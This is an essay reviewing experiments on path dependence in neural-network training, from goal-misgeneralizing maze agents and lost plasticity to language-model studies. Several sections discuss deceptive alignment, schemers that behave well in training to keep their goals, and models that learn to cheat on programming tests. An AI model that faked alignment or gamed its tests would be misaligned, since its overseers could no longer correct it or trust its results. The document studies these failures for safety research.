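This seems to be because screens make yellow by combining red and green light. An agent can recognise a yellow line through either colour channel, and which one it relies on depends on the random seed, although many agents used both. So the agents looked consistent only because of the objects in the original test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had the same reward and learning rule and mostly navigated equally well, yet they pursued different objects. This is the same situation as in the example of the two routes to the bin, but in real networks.

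They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained ten such agents would have about a 2% chance of getting one with that preference.

### Agents that stop learning

Unlike the maze agents, which had learned their task, some agents get stuck far below the maximum, which is a problem for premise 2. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using a method that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The method normally updates the network once per step, but in one experiment they updated it 100,000 times on the agent's first 100 steps before returning to normal training. After almost a million further steps, the agent still had not recovered. They use the term "primacy bias" for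 this tendency to overfit early experience at the expense of later learning.

That training setup is unrealistic, but an agent with nine updates per step also performed badly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave that agent's stored experience to a newly initialized network, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The stored experience was therefore sufficient, but the old network could no longer learn from it.

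To fix this, they periodically gave part or all of the network new random weights while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated robot tasks, this raised the average score from 501 to 656 for one method and from 569 to 762 for another. Resets helped even when the new weights came from the same random seed, so an unlucky starting point doesn't explain the problem.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) described a failure that can come much later in training. The researchers used PPO to teach a simulated ant to walk and kept the task the same for 50 million steps. Average performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode and most units in its network had become dormant. This contradicts even the weak form of the convergence argument, because longer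 training on the same reward moved the agent away from the maximum. It also shows how far practice can be from theory, since PPO builds on the natural policy gradient, which converges quickly when gradients are exact.

Networks can lose plasticity, meaning the ability to learn, even when their training involves no reward signal. Dohare and colleagues trained image networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

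A penalty on large weights reduced the damage in both settings. Continual backpropagation, which keeps giving new random weights to a tiny share of little-used units, worked better. A defender of the convergence argument can fairly reply that premises 1 and 2 are about competent learners, such as the repaired one, but must then accept that ordinary backpropagation alone doesn't make a learner competent. These experiments measured only performance, so they don't show which of several equally good policies a repaired agent would reach.

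### Learning from one's own behaviour

Reinforcement learning should be more path-dependent than learning from fixed data, because reward barely strengthens a correct action that the learner rarely chooses. Suppose the office robot has to learn one correct action, which it currently chooses with probability p. If a teacher shows it the correct action each time, training raises log p, and under the softmax formula the score for that action rises at the rate 1 − p. If the robot has to find the action by trial and reward, training raises p itself, and the score rises at the rate p(1 − p). When p is one in a thousand, the first rate is near its maximum and the second is a thousand times lower.

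A fixed dataset also keeps supplying the same examples whatever the network does. A network that mistakes cats for dogs will keep receiving correctly labelled images of cats. But a robot's habits determine what it sees next, and the resulting data can reinforce those habits, as with the cupboards in the kitchen and the corridor. Dohare and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour affects its data even if the environment never changes.

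However, the primacy bias experiments are weak evidence for this loop. The fresh network learned well from the failed agent's data, so a lack of useful experience had not caused the failure. Another agent made no progress on a balancing task even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded attempts. In these cases the main problem was in the network, not the data. Nikishin and colleagues expect the two problems to compound, because an agent that learns poorly will also collect poorer data.

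### Two scenarios for networks trained on fixed data

Evan Hubinger described two scenarios in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. With high path dependence, predicting the result requires following the route that training takes, asking how many changes the network must go through and how much each improves its performance. With low path dependence, training finds the simplest solution whichever route it takes, so predicting the result requires knowing only the data and what counts as simple for the network. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought that both scenarios, and cases in between, were possible.

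His main example of high path dependence was an experiment with BERT, an early language model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples. On new examples of the same kind, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. On these pairs, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Such large differences were confined to certain cases, and the copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main kinds of test sentence.

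Longer training might not have made the copies converge. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding that copies that used grammar and copies that mostly matched words lie in separate basins of the loss, the error that training reduces. To move between basins, a network generally has to pass through weights with a higher loss, which gradient descent tends to avoid.

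In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), some networks settled on a rule for unfamiliar sentences, based on either grammatical structure or word order, while others kept switching between the two. Training loss and performance on familiar kinds of sentence were stable and almost the same for every seed, so you couldn't tell from a flat training curve whether a network's behaviour on unfamiliar sentences had stopped changing.

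Hubinger cited grokking as evidence of low path dependence, arguing that a network that groks an arithmetic task always ends up with the exact solution. He also cited research that includes *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random sample of the data.) *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compared how often training finds a given function with how likely random weights that fit the training data perfectly are to produce it. The two probabilities matched closely, and a tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the results. This suggests that the details of gradient descent matter little, but it doesn't show that every run ends the same way. If random weights produced two functions equally often and training found each of them half the time, the match would be perfect, but two runs would still disagree half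 the time.

Newer experiments support parts of both scenarios. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy and the stages of learning were very similar between seeds, apart from two outliers. The paper also measured agreement between seeds on individual answers, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If there are four equally common answers, 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

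Meanwhile, each model's answers kept getting closer to its own final answers. The models were therefore settling on different answers, contrary to what the weak form of the convergence argument would suggest. But the models were small, and some of the disagreement may come from questions on which they were guessing.

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, tested whether grokking leads to a different solution from steady learning. They produced both kinds of learning in the same kind of network by scaling its starting weights up or down. One task was to add numbers modulo 113, where the count goes back to zero after 112, and the other was to decide whether a grid of magnetic spins was ordered. On both tasks, the two kinds of training produced the same features, such as the energy of the grid in the spin task. But on the addition task, some of the steadily trained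 networks encoded the features much more compactly. In an extreme case, they could delete 95% of the weights and lose only 5% of the accuracy. This advantage disappeared when they increased the number of examples per update from 64 to 200, and the spin task showed no such pattern.

*Same features, different encodings*, a related conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, reports the same features for a third task and differences in efficiency of up to a factor of ten. If values are what an agent's choices pursue, a different encoding of the same behaviour doesn't change those values. The choice of data also helped produce the agreement. In the spin task, the experimenters deliberately included grids that a network would misclassify if it relied on total magnetization instead of energy. Without those grids, the two features would have differed less in how well they classified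 the data.

A deliberate change early in training can also have a lasting effect. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* described a small network trained with a penalty on its weights for about 100 steps and then without it. The network kept a different decision boundary for at least 5,000 further steps. A sceptic accepted that an early change could have this effect but would not call it path dependence if nearly all ordinary runs reached the same result. Both can be right, since a result that varies little between ordinary runs may still be easy to change deliberately.

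### If training would end at the same model anyway

Hubinger focuses mainly on two models that both perform perfectly in training. One shares its trainers' aims, while the other is deceptively aligned, meaning that it has different aims and behaves well so that training won't change them. Both get the same reward, so in the low path dependence scenario the outcome depends on which is simpler for the network. Different things may be simple for a brain, so it could end up with different values after the same rewards.

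Joe Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, considers whether the path of training affects which kind of model it finally produces. If gradient descent favours one kind of model over another in a direct comparison, and can find a way to it, then enough training will lead there. For example, schemers, which earn reward now to gain power later, may be simpler than other models because they can have simpler goals, but slower because they spend effort working out when to defect. If speed matters more than simplicity, training could first build a model with long-term goals and then gradually turn it into one that just seeks reward, while the reverse could happen if simplicity matters more.

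Carlsmith doesn't claim to know which view is right. He assumes that the order in which training builds models can have a lasting influence, and observes that discussions of scheming often take this for granted. In the usual story, a schemer appears fairly early and then keeps itself in place by earning all the reward it can, so that the reward creates no pressure to change it.

Training may also be unable to reach the preferred model. Suppose a model's goal is to get gold coins in the current episode. Without the time limit, its goal would be to get coins over all time, which could motivate scheming. This is a small change to the description of the goal, but gradient descent makes small changes to weights, and each has to look like an improvement. Carlsmith doubts that such a gradual route exists, though he can't rule it out in a network with so many weights. Grokking shows that networks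 sometimes move from one solution to a quite different one, but the separate basins of the BERT copies suggest that this doesn't always happen. Even if there is a route, a slight preference may take a very long time to have any effect, as in the robot's near-ties.

### Resets, larger networks and broader data

Defenders of the convergence argument can reply that these failures reflect immature engineering and would shrink with resets, larger networks and broader data. The experimental results support this reply for some failures but not others.

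Resets help agents that have stopped learning. In experiments by Nikishin and colleagues, resets improved average scores on the robot tasks by about a third, and more than doubled one method's score when it made 32 updates per step. But resets can't be relied on to choose between goals that earn equal reward in training. The maze agents that preferred different colours had all started from scratch. Resetting one of them without changing the training levels might replace its preference, but only with whatever another random start produces.

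The evidence on size is less favourable to the defender. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The estimated standard deviation between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, or about 100 times the variance. Both outliers among van der Wal and colleagues' 50 models were also of the largest size. However, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that size can improve a network's chances of success. Its networks learned addition and then had to add longer numbers, and they mostly either succeeded or failed. Average accuracy rose gradually with size, but at the sizes where both outcomes were common, success could still depend on the seed. None of these networks learned from reward, and even the largest of van der Wal and colleagues' models had only 410 million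 parameters, so it is unclear how far the results apply to large agents.

Defenders of the convergence argument can best reply by pointing to agents trained on broader data. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin if 2% of training levels had it in a random place. This changes the reward only slightly. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with the coin at the end got it in 59.13% of test levels, hardly more than the 55.50% of a baseline agent. At that rate, an agent that ran for the end would miss the coin in about 41% of the altered levels. Because only 2% of levels are altered, it would lose about 0.8% of its total reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), also found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them throughout the level.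 In this game, a small loss of reward was enough to remove the wrong goal, as the convergence argument predicts.

In a maze where agents had to find a piece of cheese, it took more variety to stop them from relying on location. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, and agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. An agent could go to the corner first, look for the cheese there and still do well in training. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, networks trained with some random seeds failed to settle on a rule, whatever mixture of sentences they trained on.

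Trainers also need to know which goals to separate. Carlsmith warns that thinking of every unintended goal that goes along with reward may be too difficult. In the maze with the yellow line, training with lines of other colours could have separated the red channel from the green. But the original experiment compared colour with shape, and the role of the channels became apparent only after Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the trained agents on lines of different colours.

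## Experiments with language models

In the coin and maze games, researchers found out what an agent pursued only after they had trained it. With language models, researchers can first instill habits they choose through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They can then train the model with reward and see which habits remain.

### Two characters in one model

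Barzdukas and colleagues, whose theorem explained why the robot's preference for the left route keeps growing, built language models that each contain several policies. The simplest contains two, named Alice and Bob. Every prompt is a multiple-choice question labelled A or B, and the same questions appear under both labels. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the name of the policy that produced it.

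To build the mixture, they took 375 questions and wrote four answers to each, one for every combination of policy and label. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on these 1,500 examples with five random seeds. Afterwards, the model introduced itself as Alice or Bob about half the time each, regardless of the question's label. When they started the answer with "I am Alice", the model continued as Alice.

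They then trained the model with reward on 480 questions, all labelled A. Only a correct answer earned reward, and the name didn't count. The model came to call itself Alice practically every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. When they trained on B instead, Bob took over and the model refused questions labelled A. (Accuracy on A didn't double along with Alice's share because they tested only the model's most probable answer, which exaggerates small imbalances in the mixture. In a preliminary test that sampled answers at random, accuracy went from 30% to 60%.)

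Bob gets no reward on questions labelled A, so premises 1 and 2 predict that this policy will disappear. The problem for premise 3 is that a policy that answers under both labels, which the mixture lacks, would get as much reward on A as Alice does. The original Gemma model, before any fine-tuning, got 65.1% of the questions right in the same evaluation and presumably didn't tend to refuse those labelled B. A reward that scores only answers to A can't distinguish a model like that from Alice. The fine-tuning determined which kind of model the reward training would produce.

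Gemma also generalised the change on A to B, which caused the damage. A learner with a separate table entry for each label would have left the choice of name on B at even odds.

Barzdukas and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also found it when A and B were two kinds of question instead of two labels. In another variant, the policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. Training on B selected the policy that reasoned in Chinese and refused questions labelled A. However, the model sometimes switched back to English on A, and then it occasionally answered correctly.

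In a larger version, each question has one of six labels, and each of twenty policies answers under three labels and refuses under the other three. The reward training used labels A, D and F. One policy answers under all three of these, nine answer under two, nine under one, and one under none, so the best policy gets 50% more reward than the next best. After 4,800 questions, the model almost always used the best policy. Its accuracy was about 60% under A, D and F and zero under the other labels.

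A defender of the convergence argument can reply that this training is very narrow. If training included both labels, the two-policy model could earn full reward by answering as Alice under A and as Bob under B, and the zeros should disappear. Trainers can close any gap this way if they know about it and can collect the data. Barzdukas and colleagues tested a case where trainers can't do this. The labels were years, and each of three policies answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. In the fine-tuning examples, 80% followed the 2024 policy, 15% the 2025 policy and 5% the 2026 policy. Reward training on questions from 2025 raised the 2025 policy to 81%, and further training on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

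This experiment also contains a real tie, because the 2026 policy answers every question from 2025 and so received as much reward as the 2025 policy during the first round of reward training. The 2025 policy was more common in the examples by 3 to 1, and after training its lead had grown to at least 81 to 19, or more than 4 to 1, as the theorem predicts. The model then kept refusing most questions from 2026, although answering them would have brought just as much reward.

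More training of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because training never rewarded or penalized answers to questions from 2027. The twenty-policy run used ten times as many questions as the two-policy run and ended with the same zeros. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing signs of the date from prompts where possible.

The set-up is artificial. No developer would deliberately teach a model to refuse half its questions, and the outputs of real models don't identify the policy in use. Barzdukas and colleagues could relax each simplification separately but found it hard to relax them all at once.

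It is unclear whether ordinary training builds such mixtures. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a 2026 essay, argues that it will if the model can easily tell its training environments apart and what it learns in one interferes with what it does in another. A commenter objected that the model would have to learn when to switch policies only if training alternated repeatedly between environments. If it trains on one and later on another, the newest policy is always the right one. The author had in mind laboratories that alternate between imitation and reward training, and thought this might be common, but neither the author nor the commenter had data.

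### How far reward can carry a weak start

Barzdukas and colleagues used reward mainly to select among behaviours the model had learned in fine-tuning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, examined how much reward can improve a model that can hardly do the task. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They pre-trained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and saved copies along the way. They then trained the copies on school mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers, until every run converged.

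After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the model solved about 2% of the test problems. Reward training raised this to about 18%. With 10 billion or more tokens of pre-training, reward training alone did as well as the usual sequence, in which the model first imitates worked solutions and then trains with reward. The reward-only model had never been trained on a worked solution to these problems. These results are good evidence for premise 1 and some evidence that different training routes lead to the same result.

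It supports premise 2 less well. Some runs that started from copies pre-trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens never improved, and the 18% figure excludes them. Those runs differed from the successful ones only in their random seed. Copies that solved more problems before reward training also solved more after it, so the starting policy affected both how fast training levelled off and at what performance.

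Bansal and colleagues partly tested the defender's usual reply, that training was too short. They trained until the runs converged, and giving the model more attempts per problem didn't change the final result. Changing the starting policy did help. On harder, competition-style problems, a model four times as large scored higher but gained no more from reward training. The original model gained much more when its pre-training included another 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning. "Converged" here means that performance had stopped improving, so the defender can still say that these runs were on a long plateau and never reached the limit.

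Two training routes that reach the same accuracy can also produce different models. Bansal and colleagues measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in 32 attempts. Reward training applied directly to a copy of the pre-trained model raised both this rate and the single-attempt success rate. When the model had first imitated worked solutions, reward training still raised the single-attempt rate but slightly lowered the 32-attempt rate. The models trained first by imitation also did 5 to 8 percentage points worse on tests unrelated to mathematics, while direct reward training left performance on those tests almost unchanged. The reward depended only on whether each attempt was correct, so it did not directly target the 32-attempt rate or performance on the unrelated tests.

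They also combined imitation and reward, averaging the two updates at every step. Of the methods that used one worked solution per problem, this gave the best results over 32 attempts but lower accuracy on single attempts, and it preserved the unrelated abilities. A defender of the convergence argument can fairly object that this model had a different final objective from one that finishes on reward alone. The comparison between direct reward training and imitation followed by reward is cleaner, because both end by training on the same reward and the same problems.

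A starting policy can also fail because its outputs vary too little. Researchers commonly choose the fine-tuned copy that solves the most problems on the first attempt for reward training, but Aphale and Liu (2026) argue in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that this can be the worst choice. They measured each copy's entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it always continues the same way.

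Their reward training, like that of Bansal and colleagues, uses a policy gradient method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts each problem g times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability

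pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ.

With eight attempts per group, more than half the groups carry no signal when p is below 0.083, and 85% carry none when p is 0.02.

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model with 3 billion parameters, for 1 to 5.8 passes through the same examples. They then gave five copies identical reward training for 400 steps, with three seeds each. In the table, "within ten" means at least one of ten attempts was correct. The last two columns come from an evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, and the column before them comes from one with 20.

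| Passes | Entropy before reward training | Solved at first attempt, before | Best within ten, during | Within ten, before | Within ten, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

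The copy that started with the highest score did worst during reward training. In the run described in most detail, its success rate on single attempts had fallen to 2% by step 200, well within the range where most groups carry no signal. The four copies of a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started between 35% and 41%, far above the threshold, and all improved slightly.

However, the effect looks much smaller in the larger evaluation. After reward training, the least and most fine-tuned copies are only 4.4 points apart, and all five did worse than before. It is also unclear whether entropy explains the effect. Entropy correlated with the best result during training at 0.69, but the initial success rate correlated about as strongly in the other direction, at −0.75. Both measures largely reflect how long the fine-tuning lasted. With one seed, the copy with 3.8 passes had higher entropy than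 those with 1.9 and 2.9 but did worse than either.

The defender can point out that 400 steps isn't long. In the same detailed run, the most fine-tuned copy's success rate within ten attempts fell to 17.6% at step 200 but recovered to 33.1% by step 400, so it might have kept recovering. Aphale and Liu tried a penalty for leaving the starting policy and a fine-tuning variant that discourages overconfidence, and neither closed the gap. In their conference slides, they also dismiss larger groups, because doubling g only halves the threshold. But by the formula above, with 64 attempts per problem and a p of 0.02, only about 27% of groups would carry no signal. This suggests that at least part of the failure comes from too little computation, though groups of that size take eight times as much.

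### Whether early dispositions last

These rewards measured problem-solving, so training on them could directly change that ability. Later training does little or nothing to target other traits. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's disposition to behave well can come from text about AI in its pre-training data, and whether that disposition lasts. The project came from Geodesic, which also produced the toy models of hidden motives.

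The researchers pre-trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. About a third of the scenarios had no matching invented documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

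| Pre-training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same further training, in which they imitated 2.15 million conversations and then learned from 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt that asked the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model now chose the bad option 34% of the time and the one that had read about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time, so an early difference can last through identical later training. It can also reverse, since the model that had read about badly behaved AI started out worse than the ordinary one but ended up choosing the bad option less often. Tice and colleagues suggest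 that familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

The model could also learn the good disposition late. When the documents were added only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the finished model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. The late version used about a tenth as much of the invented text. If early experience always counted for most, the gap should have been much larger.

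A defender of the convergence argument could raise two objections. First, the later training covered only about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of what came before, and its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, so it had little bearing on the choices in the scenarios. Second, it included no reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues checked the first objection by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of bad choices stayed about the same, but this extra training was no more relevant to the scenarios than the 4 billion tokens before it.

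Training that did bear on the disposition gave a different result. The team fine-tuned all four models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Other researchers had found that such narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment. It did so in all four models, and none of the pre-training texts gave consistent protection. Kyle O'Brien, one of the team, later described "modestly positive results" from a follow-up meant to make good dispositions harder to dislodge.

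Geodesic Research has since called alignment pretraining "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and mentioned that the good disposition had already degraded in replications. It is beginning to test such starting points under reinforcement learning on long tasks, with a 120-billion-parameter model. Until it has results, the evidence for lasting dispositions comes from experiments that used one pretraining run per condition and simple two-option questions, and included no reward training.

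The results fit the weak form of the convergence argument, because the disposition survived training that put little pressure on it either way but gave way under training that worked against it. A more capable model might also behave during training in ways that preserve its current goals, which would help a bad disposition last as much as a good one.

Fine-tuning a chat model on a harmless task often makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose that the model is partly drifting back towards its state before safety training, when it could hold a conversation but had not learned to refuse.

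They had no copy of that earlier state, so they built substitutes by briefly fine-tuning the pre-trained base model on helpful conversations. They fed 128 harmful prompts to a substitute and to the safety-trained model and averaged the activity inside each network. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, pointing from the safety-trained model towards the substitute. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on a harmless task, saved copies as they went, and computed

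A = (net movement along v) / (total length of the path between saved copies).

A model that moved straight towards the substitute would score 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, nine substitutes built from three sets of conversations gave very similar directions. After a pilot, Poppi and Lukas settled on a final method and ran five new fine-tunings, each on general instructions, mathematics or data formatting. All five moved the model towards the substitutes more than chance would explain. Overall, this movement made up 29.5% of the path, while 95% of chance comparisons were below 6.8%.

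To test whether this drift influences behaviour or is only a side effect, they added a term to the training objective that either blocked movement along v or reinforced it. Llama gave unsafe answers to 2.8% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 24.6% after 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. After the same number of steps, the rate was 5.7% with the drift blocked and 48.8% with it reinforced. They found the same order in models from three families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Blocking some randomly chosen directions also reduced unsafe answers, but inconsistently, so v isn't the only direction that matters.

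Most of the models' movement was in other directions, and they did not return to the earlier state. The substitutes are also not real ancestors of the chat models. The experiment does show that training can change a trait it never scores, in a direction predictable from the model's history. A defender of the convergence argument will answer that refusing was never part of the task. Poppi and Lukas tested something close to this by adding safety examples to the fine-tuning of Llama and Qwen models. Movement along v fell by 30.9% and 30.3%, and unsafe answers became less common. This supports the defender's answer, although more than two thirds of the drift remained.

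Tice and colleagues had seen no such drift when they trained their models on harmless data. One possible reason is that their models had learned good behaviour during pre-training, whereas Llama's developers had trained it to refuse afterwards. That would fit the idea that further training weakens the most recently learned behaviour first. But the two studies used different models, data and tests, and neither involved training with reward.

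### The same rewarded behaviour under different prompts

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner describe a language model that learned to cheat even though every rewarded answer was honest. They had the model solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A program could pass that test only through specification gaming, for example by treating the tested input as a special case. While the model produced its answers, a prompt encouraged it to cheat. The researchers discarded every answer in which it did, and trained the model on the honest ones without the prompt.

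After this training, the model cheated more often. Azarbal and colleagues report that this can happen even when the new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the reasoning texts contained a mention of a test case, 32% contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% contained a remark that one of the tests was wrong. A commenter suggested that the training had changed the model's reasoning more than its answers, and that its answers on new problems then followed from its reasoning. This explanation may be incomplete, since one of the researchers looked at ten of the texts and found nothing suspicious in seven.

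An honest answer earns the same reward whether it follows suspicious or innocent reasoning, but training on the two teaches the model different things. Defenders of the convergence argument have a strong reply here, however. The model imitated only 146 answers, and the training never penalised it for cheating. If it had kept attempting problems from the same distribution and lost reward for every cheat, a competent learner would eventually have stopped. The experiment shows that perfect labels aren't enough to prevent cheating after a short course of imitation, but it is weak evidence about the limit of training.

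In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models trained with reinforcement learning had learned to cheat on programming tasks that rewarded it. The models then also misbehaved on tasks unrelated to programming. When the training prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less on other tasks. Tice and colleagues count this technique, known as inoculation prompting, among the best available defences against emergent misalignment.

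*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* proposes an explanation but gives no data to support it. Under an ordinary prompt, cheating conflicts with the helpful character that the model acquired in fine-tuning, so reward training pushes the model to develop a separate, less well-behaved character. If the prompt asks for code that only has to pass the given tests, the model can cheat and still do what the user wants.

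The robot's arithmetic leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a model has two motives, following the prompt and passing the tests by any means, and starts out acting on the second 1% of the time. Under an ordinary prompt, the model works honestly when it acts on the first motive and cheats when it acts on the second. If honest work earns 0.8 and cheating earns 1.0, as in the robot's case, the exact policy gradient takes about 270 units of training time to raise the second motive's share to one half, and the share keeps rising after that. Under a prompt that asks for cheating, the model cheats and earns 1.0 on either motive, so the first motive's share stays at 99%. After long training, both models cheat on practically every task under their own training prompt, but only the one trained with the ordinary prompt will cheat when a user asks for honest work.

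A defender can correctly object that the two training runs don't count as the same training, because the prompt is part of the situation and the convergence argument applies only to learners that meet the same situations. The result therefore does not refute premise 3 when the prompts are held fixed. But someone who knew only which answers earned reward would have predicted the same values for both models and been wrong about one of them. Trainers could separate the two motives by adding tasks that require honest work and penalise cheating, but they would have to recognise the cheating. If they could do so reliably, their original tasks need not have rewarded it.

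## What large training runs show

Developers train their main models with reward for much longer than most of these experiments lasted. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) to train its model R1-Zero with reward, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for o3 as for its predecessor o1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and measures what training on that scale achieves, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total.

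### How close a long run comes to its limit

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate R after an amount of computation C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

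R₀ is the initial success rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely. The fitted values (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909) imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and nearly 98% after 100,000. The success rate in this run came close to levelling off, whereas Turner assumed that real training would not converge.

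However, it levelled off at about 65%. Nearly every problem presumably has a correct answer, so a reward-optimal policy would score close to 100%. The level it reached also changed when the researchers changed the training or the model. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

| Set-up | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Ceiling | GPU-hours to 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 0.610 | 11,800 |
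| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 0.645 | 53,500 |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 0.645 | 61,700 |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 0.710 | 25,300 |

The larger batch raises the ceiling above 0.610 without changing the size of the model or the length of its answers, so 0.610 is not a limit set by either. The model also improves more slowly at first with the larger batch. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard set-up has made 79% of its total gain, while the larger batch has made only 21% of its own.

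Some details of the learning rule also affected the ceiling. The training system used one copy of the model to produce answers and another to learn from them, and small rounding differences between the two distorted the updates. Computing the last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. One popular rule, DAPO, limits how far a single update can raise the probability of a token. Loosening this limit raised the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. Other choices, such as how to average the updates over tokens, mainly affected speed. The paper lists the choice of problems among the things that mostly affect speed, but in its first comparison, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling.

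The best evidence for the convergence argument comes from Khatri and colleagues' next experiment. They combined the best choices into one recipe, then reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the fitted ceilings were within about 0.02 of each other, which is also the margin of error they estimated from three identical runs. Going back to the DAPO rule slowed learning but hardly changed the ceiling. So once training was stable, a range of methods ended up at about the same success rate.

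They had selected those methods for stability, though. Their original method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after 6,000. In both cases, the model's answers had grown so long that the system cut many of them off. Once it was cutting off 10 to 15% of answers, performance usually fell and did not recover without intervention. The stable versions were also all policy gradient methods that used backpropagation and started from the same model, so they provide little evidence about how a brain-like learning rule would perform. Two models that each solve 61% of the problems may also solve different problems, or solve the same ones in different ways.

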